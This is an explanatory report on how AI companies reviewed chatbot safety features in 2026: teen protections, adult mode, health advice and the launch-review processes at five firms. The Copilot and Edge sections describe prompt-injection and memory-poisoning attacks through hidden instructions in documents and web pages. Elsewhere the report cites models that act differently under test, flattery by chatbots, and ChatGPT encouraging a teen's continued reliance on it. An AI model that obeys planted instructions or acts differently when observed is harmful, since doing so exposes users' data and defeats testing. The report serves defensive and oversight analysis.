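Protections for teenagers work only if the company knows who is a teenager. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, and patterns of use. If the user is probably a minor according to the model, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and some other content. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

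OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

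A company can lower this error rate by treating more uncertain accounts as minors, but it will then mistake more adults for minors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stricter setting halved the number of missed minors to six million but put another 5% of 900 million adults in the teenage version. Those 45 million adults would have to send a selfie or accept the restrictions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the system protects teenagers from. Missing 12% of minors may be tolerable if the adult version differs only slightly from the teenage one, but it is much harder to defend if the adult version offers erotica.

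### Adult mode

On the day OpenAI introduced its council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Altman said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to release the feature in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

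OpenAI briefed the council in January. All eight members reportedly objected. They argued that AI erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

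In early March, OpenAI postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026).

This decision has several explanations. The council objected first, but OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months afterwards, so the objection alone did not stop the launch. Employees shared many of the council's worries and added others, such as compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content.

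The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that engineers also had trouble retraining models that had been trained to avoid sexual content. When they used data that included such content, the models also wrote about illegal acts, and these were hard to filter out. According to the article, age prediction was wrong for about 10% of users. This is a different measure from 12% of minors, but either error rate would be awkward for a product meant only for adults.

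Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation on an adult mode for ChatGPT that offered a "relatively small upside". *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, from heise online, describes their criticism and resistance inside the company as decisive in ending the plans. OpenAI attributed the decision to changed priorities, which is also plausible because it discontinued its video app Sora in the same week.

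These explanations support one another. A feature with little expected profit is easy to drop once it proves hard to build, and a unanimous warning from the company's own advisers makes the feature riskier to defend in court if something goes wrong. The council's influence is clearest in the conditions for bringing the feature back. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, one of the council's two main concerns.

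In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed adult mode. The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* reports that the company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". The public record doesn't establish that her opposition had anything to do with the dismissal.

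### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. It is a set of settings, filters and instructions that ChatGPT turns on for users it knows or believes to be between 13 and 17, rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes these main parts:

- Reminders steer students who try to shortcut their homework towards Study Mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers.
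- Parents or teenagers can set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.
- The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.
- Break reminders encourage teenagers to step away.
- Parents with linked accounts can receive alerts about eating disorders as well as self-harm.

Teachers and learning scientists helped OpenAI build Study Mode, and the American Psychological Association commented on an early draft of the company's principles for users under 18 (*OpenAI ChatGPT update designed to put teen safety first*, 2025). OpenAI also drew on in-house expertise. Allison Mishkin, its head of child development, told the Associated Press that her team had listed the cues in a model's answers that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*,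 2026).

On launch day, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that it worked. They wanted to know how often alerts failed, how long they took to arrive, how many families had linked accounts, and how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age.

### The same prompts before and after

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch, from 13 July to 17 August, and repeated the tests afterwards, from 25 August to 28 September. Adult testers posed as teenagers and used more than 4,000 prompts across the two rounds. The institute published the results on 7 October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

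For the mental health part, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts before the test and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers then checked what ChatGPT's answers to those 201 contained.

| ChatGPT's answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
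| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT did well on the most obvious dangers. It refused all romantic and sexual role play before and after the launch, and it generally didn't give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice to be sound. It also became better at involving a trusted adult. It named a hotline in 58% of relevant answers about drugs, up from 4%.

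ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, which is the Institute's headline finding. It had missed 23% before, and the difference of three percentage points amounts to about six answers, so it could easily be due to chance. The drop in answers naming a hotline is larger and less likely to be due to chance. On depression, the share fell from 63% to 3%.

Before the launch, almost every answer to a crisis prompt contained a question, and many of these questions checked on the user's immediate condition, for example whether they felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% of answers contained one. Chatbots also use follow-up questions to keep people talking, so OpenAI may have reduced them to make the product less absorbing and removed the safety checks as a side effect. ChatGPT still encouraged people to keep talking in other ways. When a tester said their friends thought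 they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", just as it had before the launch.

OpenAI's product testing also interrupted a simulated psychotic episode. At the point in the simulation where the user had gone four days without sleep, the tester saw a message asking which of two answers they preferred, because the company was trying out a new version. The system that collects this feedback apparently hadn't been set up to exclude people in a crisis.

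To check the parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert within that time. The wider tests produced four alerts, all on accounts with a long history of such conversations. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour.

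The homework protections were easy to avoid. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of attempts, but ChatGPT then did the whole assignment every time, up from about 80% of the time before the launch. During Study Hours, a teenager could leave Study Mode by deleting a short tag from the message.

Testers also tried to trigger age prediction by sending about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about middle school and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

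### OpenAI's reply and the testers' position

OpenAI said the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. Its strongest objection concerns the alerts, which take about three hours to start working after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. It thinks much of the alert testing was done too soon. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it doesn't say how many. This weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it. A worried parent linking an account would want to know about the delay, and OpenAI added it to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment.

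OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that its age prediction system can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The testers stopped after a week, so the system may have needed more time, but the topics and timing of their messages had already provided many signals besides the stated age. A company that defaults to the safer version when it is unsure could also reasonably treat "I am 13" as grounds for doubt.

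OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagree about Study Hours because they see its purpose differently. OpenAI said it had consulted education experts and teenagers and had chosen a flexible default over a lock. Common Sense Media thinks a control that parents set should stay in force. Expert advice doesn't settle the disagreement, because different experts would give different advice, and parents can't tell from the name "Study Hours" whether they are getting a flexible default or a lock.

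OpenAI also said that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18 during the period. That claim and the test result can both be correct, because real messages differ from test prompts, and a count of hotlines shown doesn't measure how often the chatbot failed to show one to a teenager who needed it.

The company also published figures on use. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% spend more than three hours at a stretch, according to *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but if 100 million of them use ChatGPT each week, 2% is two million. Researchers who studied emotional reliance in 2025 found the worrying signs among a small group of heavy users.

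The test has other limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teenage settings may not explain every difference. The Institute didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed with one another, though OpenAI had done this with its clinicians. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The testers aren't entirely independent of the companies they test. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest among its funders, and says it keeps full editorial control. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly backed a California ballot measure on children's safety (Common Sense Media, 2026). These ties would be more worrying if the verdict had been mild, since OpenAI's money is less likely to explain a harsh one. But Anthropic, another funder, competes with OpenAI, and an organisation that campaigns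 for stricter rules may be inclined to give stricter ratings. The detailed results are more useful than the overall rating of "unacceptable risk" because readers can judge them for themselves.

### ChatGPT Health

Physicians had a larger part in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026. This section of ChatGPT lets people connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI said that more than 260 physicians had commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. Their advice covered how urgently the chatbot should tell people to see a doctor.

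Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well ChatGPT Health judges the urgency of medical cases, in a study published in Nature Medicine in February. They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's sex and what relatives said about the symptoms, and compared 960 answers with physicians' judgements. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in about half of the cases that needed emergency care, it recommended something less urgent. For example, it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

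OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people normally use the product. Real users can add details and answer questions, which may improve the advice, but they may also leave out the symptom that matters. The results describe the version available in early 2026, but they still show why a company shouldn't treat the number of physicians it consulted as evidence that the advice is good. Medical device makers have to consult users and also test the finished product, and AI health features need both steps too.

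### What gives advice force

The influence of OpenAI's council depended most on when the company consulted it. Members could influence which parental controls came first because OpenAI asked them before building any. When they heard in January about the plans for adult mode, the chief executive had already announced it publicly, so they could object to the feature but no longer suggest a different one.

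Advisers also need to see test results. The council's prediction that minors would get through was a reasonable guess, but an executive can dismiss a guess much more easily than a figure of 12%. The published accounts don't say whether OpenAI gave the council this figure. Committees that monitor large drug trials usually can't end a trial themselves either, but they see results that even the researchers don't, and a sponsor who ignores their recommendation takes a serious risk.

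Publication puts outside pressure on a company. OpenAI corrected its help page within weeks of receiving the Institute's draft, but the public learned of the council's objection to adult mode from a newspaper, about two months after the meeting. If a company had to publish all the advice it received, it might stop asking awkward questions. Publishing formal objections with the company's reply would be a reasonable compromise.

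No public document gives OpenAI's council or physicians the right to block a launch. One fair argument against such a right is that part-time advisers don't face the consequences of refusing a useful product. Another is that a group that has to answer for every death may approve nothing. Working inside the company doesn't guarantee influence either, since in April 2025 OpenAI overruled the expert testers working on its own launch.

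Experts could instead set the standard that a feature has to meet. OpenAI has turned its clinicians' advice into tests that it repeats for new models, so the advice is applied even if the clinicians aren't invited back. But its published tests have no pass mark. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires 95% on crisis referrals for each of its five most severe harms, and ChatGPT for Teens fell short on three. If OpenAI's physicians had agreed on such a figure with the company before August, a score below it would have delayed the launch without anyone having to argue for the delay.

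## Company launch reviews in 2026

A pass mark can delay a launch only if someone checks the feature against it before release. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all described how they make these checks. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to mention, and outsiders can rarely confirm that the process works as described. Meta is a partial exception because journalists obtained internal documents about its plans.

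### Microsoft's revised standard

Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard in the year to mid-2026. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part. The new version has separate requirements for models, platform services (tools that developers use to build their own AI products) and applications (products that people use directly).

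Each category has some core requirements that always apply. Microsoft adds scenario requirements in particular situations, such as when the software can act on the user's behalf. When a new kind of danger appears, the company can write a new scenario without changing the rest of the standard.

One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. Teams must stop the AI from behaving as if it were human and set limits that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it. The policy gives young people stronger protection. The invented company's memory feature would fall under such a policy, so its reviewer would have to consider whether the feature makes a lonely teenager more attached to the chatbot, as well as whether it reveals a health detail to the wrong person.

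### The central check before release

A review at Microsoft starts with a few factual questions about the planned product or feature. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and send the team a list of requirements. The team then lists the risks, measures them and adds safeguards. Before release, a central group checks this work. Microsoft centralised approval when it began adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to many products at once and wanted them all to meet the same standard, according to its *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly and at scale*.

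Some features also need a Sensitive Use review. The triggers are much the same as in 2022, and product teams must still report such uses to the Office of Responsible AI, according to Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. About 30% of them involved agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Microsoft also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The team therefore can't have fully attacked most of the features, and reviewers must have relied largely on automated tests and the product teams' own results.

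The opening questions resemble Meta's planned questionnaire and share its weakness, because the product team's answers determine how closely anyone else reviews the feature. Asking for facts helps, since an engineer can say more reliably whether a feature keeps information between conversations than whether it is risky. Microsoft says it has added quality control to the sorting but doesn't report how often it finds a feature in the wrong category.

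The report also doesn't include the number of releases that Microsoft's reviewers delayed or refused. It describes the 2,500 cases as reviews in one place and as submissions "to receive guidance from experts" in another, so it is hard to tell how often a release required the reviewers' approval. A council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer oversees the programme every quarter, but it can't examine individual features at a rate of ten a day. The clearest stopping rule in the report applies to a support chatbot on Microsoft's website, whose teams halt deployment if its automated test results fall below a set standard.

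In May 2026, Microsoft began a limited release of Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States. The product lets people combine questions about their health with their medical records. Microsoft says it chose these adults to match the participants in its earlier user research, which makes that research more useful.

### Copilot's memory

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can remember facts about a user between conversations. According to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the feature went through a Sensitive Use review. In 2025, Microsoft also started a programme to examine new abilities before the company has formal rules for them, and memory was one of the first subjects. The company also discussed memory with outside specialists at a workshop with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group.

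Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) sets out the main security risk of giving an assistant memory, which is that an attack no longer has to succeed within a single conversation. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a user opens a shared document containing an attacker's hidden instructions for the assistant. Copilot reads the document and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instructions. Copilot changes its memory as the attacker wanted, and from then on the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. Someone who examined either conversation alone might not notice the attack.

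Microsoft's researchers also found a commercial version, in which the links behind "summarize with AI" buttons carried hidden instructions, such as to keep favouring certain products in later recommendations. A user who clicked one could get biased shopping advice for months.

Microsoft's AI Red Team has developed expertise in planting false memories, and Copilot now has several safeguards against this technique. Before Copilot saves anything, classifiers look for malicious instructions and remove them. When Copilot makes an explicit change to its memory, another check compares the change with what the user asked for. Copilot also logs memory updates, and a customer's security staff can search the log. Employers can control Copilot's memory through company-wide settings.

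One of Microsoft's design principles is that software outside the model should control who can access a memory, because instructions to the model are not a reliable security boundary. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a one-sentence instruction almost completely stopped models from bringing up sensitive history, but nobody was trying to get around it. This is consistent with Microsoft's principle, because an instruction may be enough to make a chatbot tactful without being enough to stop someone trying to steal data.

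Another principle in Microsoft's account is to recheck a memory before using it, since it may have become outdated or misleading. This would help when a chatbot has stored a user's bad month as "has depression". The rest of the account is mostly about attackers and barely covers cases where a chatbot accurately remembers a death in the family but mentions it at the wrong moment.

Three outside security researchers, Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror, contributed to the design by reporting cases to Microsoft that the example draws on. Microsoft credits Rehberger as the first finder. Pre-release review probably missed at least part of the problem, although Microsoft doesn't say what its own testers already knew.

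A later extension lets Copilot use a person's whole chat history to personalise its answers. Microsoft told administrators that a public preview would begin in mid-November 2025. It first planned the general release for early January 2026, then moved it to mid-September. The preview could have revealed safety problems, but ordinary engineering trouble could also explain the eight-month delay. The check on explicit memory changes may not help much when Copilot draws on old conversations directly, so safety depends more on whether Copilot examines old material before using it.

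### Browse with Copilot

Browse with Copilot lets the assistant click, type and move between pages in Microsoft's Edge browser. A user can ask it to find a hotel, for example, and watch it work. Microsoft first released the feature on 23 October 2025 under the name Actions in Edge, as an experimental preview that users had to switch on.

Microsoft's help page *Browse with Copilot* lists four risks. Copilot may misunderstand a request, expose financial details or make an unauthorised payment, come across private information, or obey instructions hidden on a web page (prompt injection). In Microsoft's example of prompt injection, someone asks Copilot to order the ingredients for a recipe, but the recipe page contains invisible instructions to go to another site and collect sensitive information instead.

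The product team tested the feature with realistic attacks, according to Microsoft. The danger was already well established, because researchers, including Microsoft's own security staff, had published working attacks on other early browsing agents. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), which accompanied the preview, describes three lines of defence:

- Copilot reads less untrusted material. By default it can work only on a selected list of sites, and it asks before using any other. Edge blocks known scam sites, and a filter looks for malicious instructions in what Copilot reads.
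- Other checks look for signs that Copilot has strayed from its task. If a second model thinks a site is unrelated to the request, Copilot asks whether to continue. It also asks before continuing on sensitive sites, such as those for email, banking or health.
- If an attack gets through, Copilot can do only limited damage. It can't use saved passwords, download files, open other programs or change a site's access to the camera.

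The last group is the most dependable because it works even when the model has been fooled and the user isn't paying attention. Kletz's advice about chemicals also applies to passwords, because an assistant can't give away passwords it doesn't have. But withholding passwords gives only limited protection, since Copilot can use the browser's cookies and is therefore signed in to any site where the user is. An attacker doesn't need the password to read the email of a user who is already signed in.

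Asking the user has a different weakness, because people get used to approving. In Microsoft's own illustration, Copilot asks whether Wikipedia is related to the task, and people who have approved Wikipedia five times may well approve the sixth site without reading its name. They can also choose "always allow" for a site. The help page lists a "Light" setting that lets Copilot act on most sites without asking, and Microsoft labels it the least secure.

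Two of the defences were still in testing when the preview opened. One, called spotlighting, marks the text of web pages so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The other checks the model's internal activity for signs that outside material has changed its goal. Microsoft said the preview was for a small group of users and researchers who understood the risks, which makes releasing it with unfinished protections easier to justify.

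The feature has since started to reach consumers who pay for Microsoft 365 Premium in the United States. Employers can opt in to a separate limited preview, according to Microsoft. On its help page, Microsoft still calls the feature experimental and advises people to keep Copilot away from banking, card details, identity numbers and medical records, yet suggests starting requests with words such as "Book". Booking usually involves paying, and Copilot then asks the user to take over and enter the card details. This arrangement is reasonable, but it relies on people following advice on a page that most of them will never open.

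### Google's two routes to approval

Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, describes layers of protection from research and written policies to testing, safeguards, launch review and monitoring. Google also delays some releases in certain languages and regions to allow time for safety work, and applies stricter rules to users under 18.

Google reviews models and applications through different routes. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through the company's launch software, central risk reviews by experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. Google also has a council on artificial general intelligence, which includes senior managers and board members, but it advises on long-term questions and doesn't approve features.

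A new version of Gemini, Google's main model, would therefore go to DeepMind's forum, while a browsing agent in Chrome that runs on Gemini would take the application route. This split makes sense because a model's reviewers can test whether it flatters users or helps with cyberattacks, but they can't know everything that products will later connect it to. Reviewers of the Chrome feature can see that it works inside a browser where the user is signed in to a bank.

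Google could approve a better model and then use it in an application that passed review a year earlier. If this doesn't count as a new launch of the application, nobody has reviewed the combination. The memory tests by Xu and colleagues showed how much difference a change of model can make.

Google reports that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier models. The outside comparison mentioned earlier placed the later Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic of ten models. Both results can be right, since a model can be less sycophantic than its predecessors and still more sycophantic than its competitors. A forum that only compares a model with its predecessor could approve such a model.

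Google's safeguards for the Chrome agent are similar to Microsoft's for Edge, and both companies ask for confirmation before a purchase. But in Chrome, a separate model reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it, whereas Edge's relevance check pauses and asks the user. A veto works even if the user has stopped paying attention, though it will sometimes block something the user wanted. Google also runs automated attacks against the agent. Its researchers write a varied set, and language models produce many more versions of them.

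Human testers still do part of the work. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, sound, images, video and agents. Counts like this, or Microsoft's 100 operations, are hard to compare because each company defines an exercise differently.

### Meta's automated decisions

Meta has gone furthest in letting software decide which products need human review. Under the 2025 plan that Allyn and Bond reported for NPR, software would decide up to 90% of product risk assessments from a team's answers to a questionnaire. If the team behind the hypothetical memory feature answered that it stored health details, the system might instantly require a delete button and a time limit on storage. The team would add both, confirm that it had done so, and launch, possibly without anyone else having tried the feature.

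Meta conducts an unusual number of reviews, partly for legal reasons. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires it to review every new or modified product for privacy before launch and document its decisions. The requirement covers many small changes, most of which don't need a meeting.

A former Meta executive told NPR anonymously that the plan would create higher risks because the company would launch more things faster, with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, another former employee, accepted that automation could streamline reviews but thought their quality would suffer if it went too far. The plan left decisions about products and data in the European Union to Meta's office in Ireland.

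Meta replied that AI does not make the risk decisions, because the software only applies rules that people wrote. This answers the fear that a language model might approve a product because the team described it persuasively, but it doesn't answer Krieger's concern. If the software approves this year's feature within seconds under a rule written last year, no person has looked at the feature.

The effect depends on how accurately the questionnaire sorts changes. Suppose Meta carries out 20,000 reviews a year and software decides 90% of them. People would still review 2,000, which is close to Microsoft's yearly total. That could be a better use of their time than skimming all 20,000. But if the questionnaire wrongly classed 1% of the other 18,000 as routine, 180 risky changes a year would launch without a human review.

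In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation and told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual reviews. In a 2026 post, it presented AI as the future of risk review. Meta said in 2025 that it was auditing the automated decisions, and auditing is the right way to find those 180 cases. Publishing the error rate would let others judge whether the system works.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

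In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes reviewing a model before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and again before it goes from staff to the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A safety case requires the people who want to release a model to show that it is safe. A reviewer can reject their argument for lack of evidence without having found a specific fault. The testers who doubted the April 2025 update, by contrast, had to persuade colleagues who had favorable metrics.

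The reviews described in the post mainly cover the dangers of very capable models, and they start when a model moves from one stage to the next. A change to ChatGPT's memory or parental alerts on an existing model might never trigger one. The commitments OpenAI made in May 2025 are still more relevant to everyday harms.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a Safeguards team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product work, data and engineering. According to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the rules for use, advises on training, tests models before release and watches for misuse afterwards. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond in conversations about self-harm.

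The same post describes a review that changed a feature. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, tests showed that it could help people create and distribute spam. The team developed new ways to detect this, made it possible to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts, and added protection against prompt injection. A team that only wrote rules for the model would have been less likely to build a switch for individual accounts.

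### The five processes compared

The table summarises how the companies describe their own processes. The Meta row also uses NPR's reporting and the terms of the 2019 settlement.

| Company | What triggers a review | Who decides | Independence from the product team | What it publishes | After an update or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A planned AI release, with extra review for sensitive uses | Central reviewers and the Office of Responsible AI | Reviewers are separate, but the team answers the first questions and does much of the testing | Yearly report, case studies, guides to individual products | Monitoring, incident response, further reviews of new features |
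| Google | The launch of a model or application | DeepMind's forum for models, expert reviews and other forums for applications | Central experts take part | Yearly report, model cards | Monitoring of use, feedback and outside reports |
| Meta | Any new or modified product | Written rules for most cases, people for new or complex ones | Weak where the team confirms its own compliance | General descriptions | A modified product needs another review |
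| OpenAI | A model's move to staff use or to release, and changes in its behaviour | The company's leaders, after advice and tests | Testers and advisers work separately, but leaders can overrule them | System cards, including some for small updates | Repeated tests, A/B results, rollback |
| Anthropic | New models and risky new abilities | Safeguards advises and tests; the final decision-maker for features is unclear | A separate team that works closely with product staff | System cards, posts about safeguards | Monitoring of misuse, limits on accounts |

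Meta reviews the widest range of changes, because it has to review even small ones, but it plans to give most of them the least human attention. OpenAI's new reviews are more thorough but cover fewer events. A company probably needs both a quick check for every change and a slower review for the few that matter, though it is hard to tell which changes those are.

OpenAI publishes the most useful information about individual updates, since its system cards include results that got worse. Microsoft explains more about how its review works but tends to leave out the scores. For example, it says that tests of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, without giving a figure or a point of comparison. None of the five companies regularly publishes how many consumer features its reviewers turned down.

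At all five companies, the reviewers work for the company whose product they are judging. Separating them from the product team removes one source of pressure, but their own managers may still want the launch. Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which gives an overruled reviewer another way to raise an objection. This is useful, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

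### Why features that act need checks after release

Users can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a browsing agent may have already sent an email by the time the user sees the mistake. OpenAI had no actions to undo when it withdrew its flattering chatbot update in 2025. Withdrawing a faulty agent, however, doesn't cancel its purchases or recover a document it sent to a stranger.

The danger can also grow when the product hasn't changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does a million tasks a day and reads 20 pages for each. If one page in 100,000 contains an attack, the agent encounters 200 attacks a day. If its filters stop 99% of them, two succeed. Then attackers find a wording that gets past the filters half the time and put it on ten times as many pages. Now 1,000 attacks succeed every day, even though the review before launch may have been accurate about the attacks that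 existed then.

If 1,000 attacks succeed each day, a fix that takes six hours limits the total to 250, while one that waits for next month's update allows about 30,000. Microsoft says it can block a confirmed scam site for all Edge users within minutes and update the list of pages Copilot isn't allowed to read within hours. But someone has to notice the attack first, and a person whose agent has shared their calendar may see nothing unusual on the screen.

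Tests before release are also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompts seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. The models may therefore behave better in real situations than they did in that study, but a difference in either direction makes a test a poorer guide to what an agent will do with a real inbox.

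Companies need reports from people outside the company and records of what their agents did. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. It classed 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability", the same answer it gave the researcher who got around the redesigned Recall. Some of these reports were surely mistaken, but others may describe a product that works as intended and is still unsafe for some people. A reviewer of the next version would want to read them.

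The records can also fail. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who opened what. Microsoft could check whether this had happened only because a second logging system had captured the activity. It searched more than 90 million entries in that system, found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to harm customers, and repaired the audit log.

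## What studies of practitioners found

Company reports explain how a safety review should work, but the people who carry out reviews know how often they work that way. Researchers have been publishing studies of these practitioners since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) brings this research together, covering 161 studies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, including much of the product review described so far.

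### The evidence in the review

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies of people working in industry and stopped collecting in August 2025.

Most of the evidence comes from what people told researchers. Of the studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal why a team skipped a test, a reason companies rarely publish, but not how often teams skip tests. People who volunteer for interviews about responsible AI also probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

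Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly judging their own field and their employer's industry. Their quite blunt criticism of companies makes the tie less worrying, but the tie could still have affected which improvements they noticed.

A bigger limitation for chatbots is that most of the studies looked at older kinds of AI, which predict or classify things. The authors say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia.

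### From individual advocates to routine tests

The review's clearest example of progress is fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Many participants in the early studies had never done any. When testing did happen, it was usually because one developer cared about it or the public had already complained. Some developers found a bias "by happenstance", and others started checking after "water cooler conversations".

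Since 2023, more practitioners have described established tests that their teams run routinely. Some teams now consider bias while they are still deciding what problem the system should solve, and user researchers contribute evidence from the people who will use it. Companies have also created jobs for responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Employers now judge some staff partly on how well they document tests, a change from judging product teams mainly on how quickly they launch.

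Each study interviewed different people, so some of the apparent progress could come from differences in who was interviewed. Vaast, whose work is in the review, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners also saw a shift, but in how seriously people took AI ethics rather than in what they tested.

New jobs and procedures don't guarantee safer products. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork but makes the same decisions as before. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating formal procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of diligence even where little had changed. A chatbot company's impact assessments could similarly serve as evidence of diligence without changing the company's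 decisions.

### Four problems that remain

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners often lack the training to use the tools they have. In one of Deng's own earlier studies, participants tried to make a system fair by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because other details, such as job history, can reveal it. Balayn found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Generative AI has widened this gap. A system that approves or rejects loans has two possible answers to compare across groups, but a chatbot can write almost anything, and practitioners struggle to define a fair answer.

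Practitioners' most common complaint is weak support from their employers. Reviewers work to deadlines and budgets that product teams set, so they often have time only for a superficial check. When their work would cost money or delay a launch, leaders frequently push back. Many reviewers fear that their work is becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, almost the same phrase that Krieger used about self-assessments at Meta. The problem is worse at start-ups, since a company struggling to survive has little time for safety review. Practitioners say that pointing to a law is one of the more effective ways to get resources, and that doing so can persuade a company to hire people and write policies even before the law takes effect.

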